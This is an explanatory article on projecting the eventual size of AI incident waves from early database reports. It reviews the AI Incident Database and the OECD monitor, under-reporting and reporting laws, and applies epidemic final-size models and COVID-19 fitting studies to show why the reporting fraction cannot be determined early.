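# Estimating the full scale of a wave of AI incidents from early reports

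## AI incidents, reports and the cases nobody records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. The broad category includes a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm setting off a stock market crash, police arresting the wrong man after a facial-recognition match, and a scammer phoning a mother with a clone of her daughter's voice. Researchers collect reports of such events in public databases, much as aviation authorities do for accidents and near misses, hoping to help developers and regulators prevent similar incidents.

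AI incidents of the same kind often come in clusters. Someone finds a new way to misuse a tool, or a company ships a flawed product, and cases climb for a time before they die away or settle at a steady level. An incident wave is that whole rise, up to the point where it ends or levels off. Regulators, police forces and the companies involved want to know early how big a wave will get, but at that stage they have only a few news stories. Epidemiologists face a similar problem in the first weeks of an outbreak, when they have some confirmed cases and an unknown number of others, and they use equations to project the final size from that limited data. Before applying those equations to AI incidents, it helps to know what a record of AI incidents consists of.

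### Two databases made out of news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on contributors who submit links, mostly to news articles but also to some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors decide whether each story describes an incident and group all the articles about one event under one numbered entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The harm need only be alleged because the editors rely on what a newspaper or a plaintiff asserts.

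A small group of people submits most of the reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Submissions of new incidents are even more concentrated. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 of them, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors and 93 for the next person on the list. More than half of the database comes from what Atherton read and followed up.

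The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, automates its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software takes in clusters of articles about the same AI-related event from a news platform, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. This method captures much more, but articles that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death may count as a second event. AIM also picks up warnings. In September 2026 it listed as hazards a United Nations official's call for urgent action on AI and a television interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic.

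Both collections are growing. AIID held a little over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 1,200 on 13 October 2025. Atherton's quarterly series, *AI Incident Roundup*, shows the pace since then, with posts covering August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), November to January (Atherton, February 2026) and May to July (Atherton, August 2026). On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697.

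| Period | Entry numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 (from the gap in the numbering) | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| 1 August to 21 September 2026 | 1619–1697 | 79 |

AIM is about ten times the size of AIID. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in the spring of 2026, and by mid-September the total had reached about 17,000. Much of the difference between the two databases comes from hazards and duplicates. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing hazards and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 distinct incidents since the start of 2016.

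### What a rising count mixes together

Suppose the entries for some harm double in a year. The AI system may have become twice as dangerous. Or twice as many people may have used it, at the same risk to each. Or journalists may have grown twice as keen on the subject while nothing else changed. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both start from this problem, which can be put as a product:

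recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × f

Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The reporting fraction, f, is the share of all cases that are recorded. The number of recorded cases is the product of exposure, the rate of harm per unit of exposure, and f, so the count alone does not determine any of the three.

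Exposure to AI has grown. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures showing that ChatGPT went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025.

The reporting fraction also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. Atherton told TIME that the rise in entries partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). His own choices also affect which incidents are recorded. While working on stories about faked videos around an election in Kosovo, he went back through the local press to see what else it had covered. At least fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters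 as a measure of how often harm occurs. The reporting fraction appears to be changing at AIM too. According to a note on its page, incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the three factors separately for one harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when a US user seeks support. They estimated that users sought such support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in AIID rose from two to twelve over the same two years.

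Entries in the database rose sixfold, but on these estimates the danger per conversation nearly halved, while use tripled and the number of entries per million bad conversations rose from about one to three. The estimates are rough. They rely on a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they apply that figure to every other company's chatbot and to both years. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, use rose and harm per use fell in 59% of runs. Both rose in 10% of runs, and the rest gave no clear answer.

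### Late, unreported and unnoticed

Mengesha and colleagues name six filters that a case must pass before it becomes a database entry. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, make a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then capture the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. The losses compound, so if every filter let through 70% of cases (an invented figure), only 12% would become entries.

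Recorded incidents are also likely to be unrepresentative. If a chatbot produces something shocking for an American user who posts it online, the incident has a good chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having recorded the problem.

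Cases can be missing from a count in three different ways, and each needs its own remedy. Some are recorded late. In October 2022 a local television station in Kansas reported that a police lieutenant had used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. AIID's entry for the case dates from September 2026, although the story had been on the web throughout. The reporting delay, the time between an event and its entry in the record, was nearly four years. This case is extreme, but long delays are common. Abraham and colleagues found a mean of 170 days for self-driving cars. The most recent months of any series are therefore incomplete, and a curve may seem to flatten only because late entries are still missing.

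An unreported case is one that someone noticed but that no database or authority recorded. Companies know of many such cases. The six safety incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 were unreported cases while only the company knew of them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Marcus relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Most had caused no known real-world harm, and many might not qualify for AIID, but that entire database had fewer than 1,700 entries at the time. Companies also seldom tell investors about incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US securities regulator and found that the company involved had itself reported fewer than 2% of them.

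Some cases are never recognised as harm. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes, sit in on a visit to a urologist. It falsely stated in her medical record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. Green found out, and her case is now in AIID. If another patient's record had a similar error, and neither the patient nor the doctor ever read it again, the case would go unnoticed. A survey could find unreported cases that people remember, but it would miss this one. To find the error, someone would have to check a sample of the notes against recordings.

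### One entry, one person or a million images

Even with a complete list, researchers would still have to decide what to count, because a single entry can cover one case or thousands. AIID's entry 1476 concerns the wrongful arrest of one woman in Maryland. Entry 1585 concerns more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord banned by mistake, and entry 1486 an investment-scam network spanning 15,500 web domains. A single AIM entry on a New York operation against deepfake pornography sites covers about 1,200 victims. Around the turn of 2026, the chatbot Grok made an estimated 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, so one entry on them could represent more than a million images from a single week.

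The choice of unit can introduce far more error than any other source. AIID has twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, and the total was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two broad entries. In AIM, counting entries would instead overstate the number of cases. A search there returned 77 matching entries for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after duplicates and general trend stories were removed.

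Editors have no clear rule for what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, some of whose children ended up in foster care. The scandal could count as one incident or one per family, and nobody can say which day it began. The AIID team has proposed a separate label, "variant", for repeats of a known failure in the same system. Other harms, such as job losses, build up across many events, so there is no single incident to count, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a severity scale for AIID entries, leaves them out.

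Anyone making a projection has to choose a unit before counting begins. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a question with four blanks: how many events of a given kind occur in a given period, among a given group, in a given situation that exposes them? The unit can be events, victims, images, conversations or users of a technique, and these do not necessarily rise together. For example, one scammer with a voice-cloning tool may call a thousand people. If the technique passes from scammer to scammer, the number of scammers is the closest equivalent to the number of people infected in an epidemic, but nearly all the news stories are about the victims.

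### What reporting laws add

Aviation and medicine have incident reporting systems as well as press coverage, and lawmakers have begun to build similar systems for AI. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under a separate article, providers of the largest general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

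Such rules can quickly bring in cases that no journalist has heard of, but they are narrow. The two state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so they may not help outsiders count cases. Requiring developers to report also helps little when the developer is unknown, as Booth found for more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision, and those reports can be used to check directly what news-based records miss.

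For most other harms, news reports are the only source of data. Suppose a new kind of voice-cloning scam produces eight database entries in its first month. More entries for that month will arrive over the next year or two. The eight may represent eighty victims or eighty thousand, some of whom still believe they sent money to a relative. Banks and phone companies are working on a countermeasure that may arrive next week or next spring. Can we estimate the eventual total from those early entries?

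## How an epidemic model gets from early counts to a final total

Epidemiologists can project a total from early counts if they also know some facts the counts leave out, such as how long an infected person stays infectious and what share of infections is recorded. This section starts with the simplest epidemic model, then adds unreported cases and countermeasures, to show where those facts enter the calculation.

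### Susceptible, infectious, removed

In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) asked why epidemics stop. They showed that an epidemic can end without the disease running out of people to infect or the germ growing weaker, the usual explanations at the time.

They used what epidemiologists now call a compartmental model, a set of equations that move a population between states. In its simplest form, a share s of the population is susceptible, a share i is infectious, and a share z is removed, meaning that these people have recovered or died and can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. Three equations give the daily change in each share:

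ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dz/dt = γ i

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The infection lasts 1/γ days on average. New infections depend on the product of s and i because each one requires contact between an infectious person and a susceptible one. As s falls, more of an infectious person's contacts are with people who have already caught the disease.

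In a fully susceptible population, one case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so the basic reproduction number, R0, is β/γ. Kermack and McKendrick never wrote this number down explicitly, as *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* points out, but they found the condition it expresses, which is that the infectious share grows only while s is above 1/R0. If R0 is below 1, an outbreak shrinks from the start and dies out. If R0 is 2, the infectious share begins to shrink once half the population has caught the disease.

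The final size follows in a few lines. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time altogether and leaves ds/dz = −R0 s. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is s = exp(−R0 z). At the end of the outbreak nobody is infectious, so everyone is either susceptible or removed, and s = 1 − z. Putting the two together gives the final-size relation, in which z is now the share of the population ever infected:

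1 − z = exp(−R0 z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the same result without calculus. If a share z of the population catches the disease and each case passes it on R0 times, the average person receives R0 z transmissions. If those transmissions fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 z), which must equal 1 − z, the share of the population that never catches the disease.

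The equation can't be rearranged to isolate z, but repeated guessing works. For R0 = 2, a first guess of z = 1 makes 1 − exp(−2z) equal to 0.86. Using 0.86 as the next guess gives 0.82, repeating the step gives 0.81, and the values settle at 0.80.

| R0 | Ever infected when the infectious share peaks | Ever infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
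| 2 | 50% | 80% |

The total is most sensitive to R0 when R0 is only a little above 1. Increasing R0 from 1.1 to 1.2, a 9% change, raises the number of cases by about three quarters. Kermack and McKendrick noticed this sensitivity and suggested that it might explain why large epidemics sometimes break out with no obvious cause. The table also shows how much of a wave is still to come at its peak, which is about half for a small outbreak.

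The relation holds for many diseases that do not fit the three equations exactly. For example, according to *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*, it still holds when there is a delay between catching a disease and becoming infectious. But z is a share of the susceptible population, so a forecaster must also know the size of that population. For an influenza outbreak in a city, it is roughly the number of residents. For a voice-cloning scam, it could be everyone with a phone, or everyone willing to run a scam.

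R0 is also hard to estimate from early counts. At the start, when s is close to 1, infections grow at a rate of β − γ per day, so R0 = 1 + (growth rate)/γ. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.25 per day, doubling in just under three days. If people are infectious for four days, R0 is 2 and 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. If they are infectious for ten days, R0 is 3.5 and 97% do. The early curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires medical evidence about how long people are infectious.

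Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. An approximate solution of their equations gave them a symmetrical curve that peaks at 890 deaths a week in the seventeenth week and totals about 8,900 deaths. The curve roughly follows the real figures, but they drew it when they already had the figures for the whole epidemic. They also warned readers not to infer the actual infection and death rates from it, because fleas carried plague from rats to people and none of the model's assumptions strictly held.

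### Adding unreported cases and countermeasures

The final-size relation does not hold if people change their behaviour partway through an epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* explains that the derivation assumes every infected person is equally likely to infect a given susceptible person. Once people start taking precautions, someone who falls ill late is less likely to infect others than someone who fell ill early. The assumption failed almost everywhere in early 2020, when governments responded to COVID-19 by closing schools and telling people to stay at home. Many infections also went unrecorded.

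*Predicting the number of reported and unreported cases for the COVID-19 epidemics* (Liu, Magal and Webb, 2020) builds a model with both complications and applies it to six countries. The model has four equations. The letters now stand for numbers of people instead of shares, a prime marks a daily rate of change, and R stands for "reported" instead of "removed".

| Equation | Whom it counts |
|---|---|
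| S′ = −τ(t) S (I + U) | susceptible people |
| I′ = τ(t) S (I + U) − ν I | infectious people without symptoms |
| R′ = f ν I − η R | people with symptoms whom the authorities have recorded |
| U′ = (1 − f) ν I − η U | people with symptoms whom nobody has recorded |

Everyone who catches the disease first spends an average of 1/ν days in I, infectious but without noticeable symptoms. A fraction f then moves to R and the rest to U, and symptoms last 1/η days on average. Since everyone passes through I, f is the reporting fraction, as before. A forecaster sees only the cumulative count of reports, which grows by f ν I a day. The transmission rate τ(t) replaces the earlier β.

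R does not appear in the first two equations because Liu and colleagues assume that the authorities isolate each reported person immediately. Reported people therefore infect nobody, while unreported people go on infecting others until they recover. Raising f in this model makes the record more complete and also slows the epidemic. Adding an entry to an AI incident database makes the record more complete but does not itself slow the wave of incidents. A scammer whose call ends up in the news can keep making calls unless a phone company or the maker of the voice-cloning tool steps in.

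Two other simplifications matter for AI incidents. U combines unreported cases with unnoticed ones, because it includes people whose symptoms are too mild to recognise. The model also has no reporting delay, so it counts each case on the day symptoms begin, whereas crashes of self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database.

For the countermeasures, Liu and colleagues hold the transmission rate at a constant value, τ1, until a day N, and then let it decay:

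τ(t) = τ1 exp(−µ (t − N)) for t after N

The number µ represents the strength of the countermeasures. At µ = 0.1, transmission halves every seven days. Liu and colleagues picked this formula because the real effects of lockdowns and testing were too complex to model directly. The formula makes transmission eventually fall to almost nothing, so any wave the model projects must end.

### Recovering the people behind the curve

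The fitting method comes from an earlier paper on the first outbreak, Liu, Magal and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding unreported cases in the COVID-19 epidemic outbreak in Wuhan, China*. In the first weeks so few people have caught the disease that S hardly changes. The numbers in I, R and U then all grow exponentially at the same rate, and so do the daily reports. A forecaster picks a stretch of days when growth looks exponential and fits this curve to the cumulative reports, CR:

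CR(t) = χ1 exp(χ2 t) − χ3

The growth rate per day is χ2. If time runs from the first day of the stretch, t1, then χ1 and χ3 are equal and the curve tracks the reports added since that day. On that first day the curve rises by χ2 χ3 reports a day. According to the equations, new reports also equal f ν I. Setting the two equal gives the number of infectious people without symptoms:

I1 = χ2 χ3 / (f ν)

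The other starting values follow from the requirement that everything grows at the rate χ2. The number of unreported people with symptoms is

U1 = (1 − f) ν I1 / (χ2 + η)

and the transmission rate that produces the observed growth is

τ1 = (χ2 + ν)(χ2 + η) / (S1 [(1 − f) ν + η + χ2])

where S1 is the number of susceptible people at the start, which Liu and colleagues set to the country's population. The basic reproduction number adds up the infections that one person causes in each stage:

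R0 = τ1 S1 [1/ν + (1 − f)/η]

The early curve gives only a growth rate and a level. The population, the lengths of both stages and f must come from other sources. The Wuhan paper acknowledges that several combinations of f, ν and η fit the same data well, and that choosing between them requires medical and biological evidence.

For China's exponential phase, which began on 20 January 2020, Liu, Magal and Webb found χ2 = 0.25 and χ3 = 800, so the curve starts at 0.25 × 800 = 200 reports a day. Their best fit has f = 0.6, with an average of 5 days without symptoms and 6 days with them. Each day a fifth of the people in I develop symptoms, and the authorities record 60% of those, so 200 daily reports require 200 / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 1,670 people in I. The formula for U1 adds another 320 people who have symptoms but have not been recorded, while the official count for all of China on 20 January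 was 291.

Any error in the fitted curve carries over into these hidden numbers. China reported 93 new cases on 20 January and 149 the next day, not 200, so the curve starts out too steep. Fitting the curve to the reported counts would give between 800 and 1,200 infectious people without symptoms.

The formula gives τ1 S1 = 0.38, so one infectious person infects 0.38 people a day at the start. Over 5 days without symptoms, that makes 1.9 infections. The 40% of people who go unreported stay infectious for 6 more days, which adds 0.9 infections per infected person on average. R0 is therefore about 2.8, with two thirds of it coming from people who do not yet have symptoms. If nobody had done anything to slow the spread, 93% of the population, or about 1.3 billion people, would eventually have been infected according to the final-size relation.

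The rest of the curve depends on N and µ. The forecaster takes N to be roughly the date when the government acted, tries several values around it, and for each one finds the µ that brings the curve closest to the reports after that day. For China the best fit has N = 27 January and µ = 0.1. With those values, each case causes less than one new case from about ten days after N, since 2.8 × exp(−0.1 × 10.3) = 1. The four equations then give a peak of around 3,000 reports a day on 5 or 6 February and a final total of roughly 62,000 reported cases, or about 104,000 including unreported ones. The total is close to the actual count of 63,242 on 6 March, but Liu and colleagues chose these values using reports up to 11 March, so the match tests how well the model can describe the wave rather than whether it could have forecast it.

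The figure of 63,242 also depends on which cases the modellers counted. In mid-February China added 17,409 patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and scans without a positive test. The modellers subtracted them because including them would have made the curve jump for reasons unrelated to the spread of the disease.

Readers who check the arithmetic against the paper will find two mistakes in it. A table caption gives both stages as 7 days, but only the values of 5 and 6 days listed elsewhere reproduce the published transmission rate for China. One sentence describes f as the share of cases that go unreported, which contradicts the paper's equations.

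### Six countries, one virus

Liu, Magal and Webb repeated the exercise for South Korea, Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The table gives their best fits and the R0 each implies under the formula above.

| Country | Growth per day | Days without / with symptoms | f | N | µ | Implied R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.25 | 5 / 6 | 0.6 | 27 January | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 0.24 | 4 / 16 | 0.9 | 27 February | 0.26 | 2.5 |
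| Italy | 0.18 | 23 / 14 | 0.4 | 10 March | 0.11 | 6.4 |
| France | 0.16 | 6 / 15 | 0.4 | 15 March | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 0.27 | 15 / 14 | 0.7 | 13 March | 0.10 | 6 to 8 |
| United Kingdom | 0.17 | 30 / 31 | 0.1 | 22 March | 0.08 | 10 |

(Germany has a range because its published transmission rate does not follow from its stage lengths.)

Some of these results are believable. South Korea, which tested widely, traced contacts and isolated people quickly, has the highest reporting fraction and the strongest countermeasures. The United Kingdom, which acted late, has the lowest reporting fraction.

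Other fitted values cannot describe the disease. In the model, an infected Briton is infectious without symptoms for a month, whereas the World Health Organization's average was 5 to 6 days. All six countries faced the same virus within a few months of each other, yet the implied R0 in Britain is four times the one in South Korea, even though British cases were growing more slowly. The fitting procedure searches for the values that bring the curve closest to the reports, so a long infectious period can make up for an error elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call the stage lengths very uncertain. The values of f in the same table were fitted in the same way, so it is hard to rely much on them.

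The exponential phase was also hard to date. Countries tightened their rules in steps, so growth slowed gradually and the phase often had no obvious last day. Italy quarantined some northern towns on 22 February, began nationwide measures on 1 March and locked down the whole country on 10 March. Liu and colleagues considered any date between 22 February and 10 March reasonable for N. They start Italy's exponential phase on 1 March in one part of the paper and on 23 February in another.

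### Before and after the turning point

A projection is best judged by how accurate it is before the wave ends. In China, new reports peaked around 4 February. In *Predicting the cumulative number of cases for the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, Liu, Magal and colleagues (2020) fitted µ to successively longer runs of data, holding f at 0.8 and N at 25 January.

| Reports used up to | Projected final total of reported cases |
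|---|---|
| 31 January | 49,600 |
| 7 February | 62,700 |
| 14 February | 62,700 |
| 21 February and later | 63,500 |

With data that stop four days before the turning point, the projection is about a fifth too low. Three days after the turning point, it is nearly exact. That is impressive, but the paper dates from March, when the wave's outcome was already known, so the form of the model and the date N could have been chosen to fit it. A cruder method is to double the 24,324 cases China had reported by 4 February, on the rule that a small outbreak is half over at its peak, which gives about 49,000.

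The Wuhan paper, which used reports only up to the end of January, better shows what the method could do at the time. Extending the exponential curve gave 118,320 reported cases in China by 6 February, nearly four times the actual 31,161. The full model with no countermeasures gave a reported total of 8.5 million in Wuhan alone. If transmission stopped completely after 25 January, the total for China was about 7,000, which the official count had already passed on 29 January. The true figure was far from both projections, which differed almost entirely because of what the modellers assumed about countermeasures.

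Europe was a harder test because the modellers published while the waves were still growing. *Predicting the number of reported and unreported cases for the COVID-19 epidemic* (Magal and Webb, 2020) contains projections dated 20 March, ten days after Italy's national lockdown and three days after France's. Magal and Webb ran the model once with f = 0.6 and once with f = 0.1. *The values and limitations of mathematical modelling to COVID-19 in the world* gives the number of cases each country had recorded by 30 June.

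| Country | Projected reported total, f = 0.6 | Projected reported total, f = 0.1 | Recorded by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 435,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| France | 470,000 | 700,000 | 163,000 |

The projections were roughly two to four times too high, except for Germany, where the error was much larger. Magal and Webb projected a peak there of 200,000 to 500,000 reported cases a day, but by the end of June Germany had recorded 194,000 cases in total.

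Magal and Webb did say that the numbers would stay high only without further major measures, and further measures came. But they had also underestimated the effect of the measures already in place. From the reports available in March, they estimated µ at 0.016 for Germany, which means that transmission would halve every 43 days. In the later fit, which used reports up to June, µ was 0.10 and the halving time was seven days. At the time of the March estimate, Germany had been closing schools and bars for only a week, and most of the infections that the closures prevented would not have been reported until later. An early projection has to estimate the strength of a countermeasure from the few days it has had to work, and small differences in timing can then change the total a great deal.

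South Korea was the exception. Its wave had already passed its peak by the end of February, and the March projections of 8,800 and 10,000 reported cases were close together. But Liu, Magal and colleagues (2020) reported in SIAM News that the country kept recording a low and roughly constant number of new cases each day after 8 March. A transmission rate that decays towards zero cannot produce this, so from that date they replaced it with a formula that holds new infections constant, and set the level to match the reports. Anyone using the model for an AI incident wave that levels off instead of ending would also have to set the steady level by hand.

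Liu, Magal and Webb later tried to show this uncertainty. They varied the start and end of the exponential phase, the date N, and f from 0.1 to 0.9, found the best µ for each combination, and measured each curve's average distance from the reports. They then plotted every curve whose average error was within 40 cases of the smallest average error. The spread between these curves is useful, but it is not a confidence interval, because no statistical rule sets the cut-off. Griette and Magal (2020), in *Understanding unreported cases in the COVID-19 epidemic outbreak*, used a cut-off of 5 in the same procedure and called their choice questionable.

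The spread of the curves depends mostly on whether the wave has peaked. For China, Liu and colleagues found that the projections varied a lot when they used reports up to 5 February, around the peak. With one more week of reports, the curves lay much closer together and matched the rest of the epidemic well. In the other five countries, too, the projections were very uncertain before the peak.

These projections cover only reported cases, the part of the total that anyone can eventually check. Estimates of unreported cases are far less certain. In Magal and Webb's March projections for Italy, lowering f from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the reported total by about 40%, but raises the total including unreported cases from 715,000 to 6.1 million. The reports used for both projections fit either value of f.

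## Why early reports cannot settle the number of unreported cases

While an outbreak is growing exponentially, the four-equation model gives the same curve of reports for any reporting fraction f, so early reports contain no information about f. Even with better case counts from Italy, Magal and Webb could not have determined whether f was 60% or 10% there.

### One curve, many epidemics

China's fitted curve grew at 0.25 a day and started from 200 reports a day, with 5 days without symptoms and 6 days with them. The formulas for the starting values and R0 work for any f, and the table gives the results for three values of f.

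| f | R0 | Unrecorded infectious people on 20 January | Total cases per report | Ever infected without countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 1,160 | 1.1 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 1,990 | 1.7 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 14,320 | 10 | 96% |

In every row, daily reports rise from 200 to about 2,400 in ten days. With a lower f, the first 200 reports represent more infected people, and the formula sets the transmission rate so that growth stays at 0.25 a day.

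R0 differs between the rows only because the model assumes that everyone on record is isolated. AI incidents have no such isolation. Without it, R0 would be 3.3 for every value of f, and f would change only the number of cases per report.

Liu and colleagues say that f is unknown and varies between countries, which is one reason their projections for f from 0.1 to 0.9 differed so much before the turning point. Even data from China's complete wave did not determine f. The group used f = 0.8 in one paper and 0.6 in another, and both came within about 2% of the actual count. With unreported cases included, the first implies about 79,000 infections and the second about 104,000.

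Liu and colleagues suggest looking at testing and deaths. If an unusually large share of recorded patients die, the record is probably missing many mild cases. But the death rate helps only if doctors already know how deadly the disease is. *Visual explanation of country specific differences in Covid-19 dynamics* (2020) points out that a deadly disease with good reporting and a milder one with poor reporting can produce the same counts of cases and deaths.

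### What the end of a wave can reveal

A quantity is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (Trejo and Hengartner, 2020) shows that f is not identifiable during exponential growth but can become identifiable later. Early on, reports are a constant multiple of infections, so they grow at the same rate whatever the value of f. Later, the number of susceptible people falls at a rate that depends on all infections, including unreported ones.

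If China had taken no countermeasures, transmission would have slowed by a tenth once about 140 million of its 1.4 billion people had caught the disease. That would have happened after 126 million reports if f was 0.9, but after only 14 million if f was 0.1, so a modeller could have told the two values apart. The real wave ended at about 63,000 reports. Even with f = 0.1, that means 630,000 infections, less than 0.05% of the population, which is far too few for the loss of susceptible people to slow transmission noticeably.

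Even with depletion, a modeller can work out f only if they know the size of the population. *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026) shows that an unknown reporting rate can trade off against the transmission rate per pair of people without changing the reports. In practice, halving f and doubling the population gives the same curve of reports from start to finish. Nobody has counted the potential voice-cloning scammers, so if a wave of such scams ends with 80 reports, there may have been 100 scammers or 10,000.

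Countermeasures make things worse, because they also slow growth. If the transmission rate can change freely from day to day, almost any value of f will reproduce a given curve exactly. Dividing each day's reports by f ν gives I, the number of infectious people without symptoms. The equation for U then gives the number of unreported people with symptoms, and rearranging the equation for I gives the transmission rate needed that day:

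τ(t) S = (I′ + ν I) / (I + U)

This works for every f that doesn't imply more infections than people. *Visual explanation of country specific differences in Covid-19 dynamics* constructs two epidemics with identical reported cases. One stops because so many people have become immune, mostly through unreported infections, and the other because of countermeasures. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) gives another pair, which both start with 800 undiagnosed and 100 diagnosed people and produce the same daily confirmed cases, but have quite different reproduction numbers. Reports of an AI scam could likewise level off because banks have started blocking the payments, or because everyone who wants to use the technique already does.

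Liu and colleagues remove some of this freedom by making transmission decay along a fixed curve. Trejo and Hengartner go further and use a single average transmission rate for each country from its first countermeasures in March 2020 to May 2021. They estimate that the United States recorded 42% of its infections and Mexico 7%, with an interval of only 6% to 8% for Mexico. I would not read that interval as the real uncertainty, because with transmission held constant, the model can produce a lasting slowdown only through depletion. If people became more careful, the estimate of f comes out too low. Trejo and Hengartner also note that studies of excess deaths found Mexican deaths were undercounted by a factor of 3, while their own estimate for infections is a factor of 15. That gap may simply reflect hospitals testing dying patients more often.

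The main evidence to the contrary comes from Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*. In their simulated outbreaks, the reporting fraction became fairly well constrained early, before the transmission and recovery rates did. They also fitted a model to daily influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. After 20 days, under the simpler of two assumptions about noise, the top of the 95% interval for the reporting fraction was only 1.8 times the bottom.

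But Karami and colleagues supplied the population in both exercises, and in the simulations they also supplied the number of people infected at the start. If a modeller knows that an outbreak began with five people, the growth rate gives the number infected by day 20, and comparing that with the reports gives f. Nobody has a count of the first users of a new AI misuse technique. Narrow intervals can also be wrong. Of the 104 estimates that they classed as tightly constrained, 27 had 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even though the simulated data came from the same model they were fitting.

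### When reporting changes during the wave

All of this assumes that f stays constant. If it changes, the reports no longer give even the growth rate correctly. Reports equal cases multiplied by f, so the growth rates of the two add up. If cases double every 30 days and coverage doubles every 60, reports double every 20 days:

1/30 + 1/60 = 1/20

Over 60 days, cases grow fourfold and reports eightfold. For a technique that each user passes on over an average of ten days, the simplest epidemic model gives an R0 of 1.23 from the true growth rate and 1.35 from the reports. Using the reports raises the projected share of the population ever affected from 35% to 47%.

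Coverage, the share of cases that get reported, cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep doubling. If cases double every 30 days, and coverage starts at 10% and doubles every 60 days, reports double every 20 days at first. Coverage must stop doubling within 200 days. If it then stays constant, reports will double only every 30 days, and observers might attribute the slowdown to a countermeasure that had no effect. Coverage can also fall, for instance when a harm stops being news. If it halves every 30 days while cases double every 30 days, the report count stays flat.

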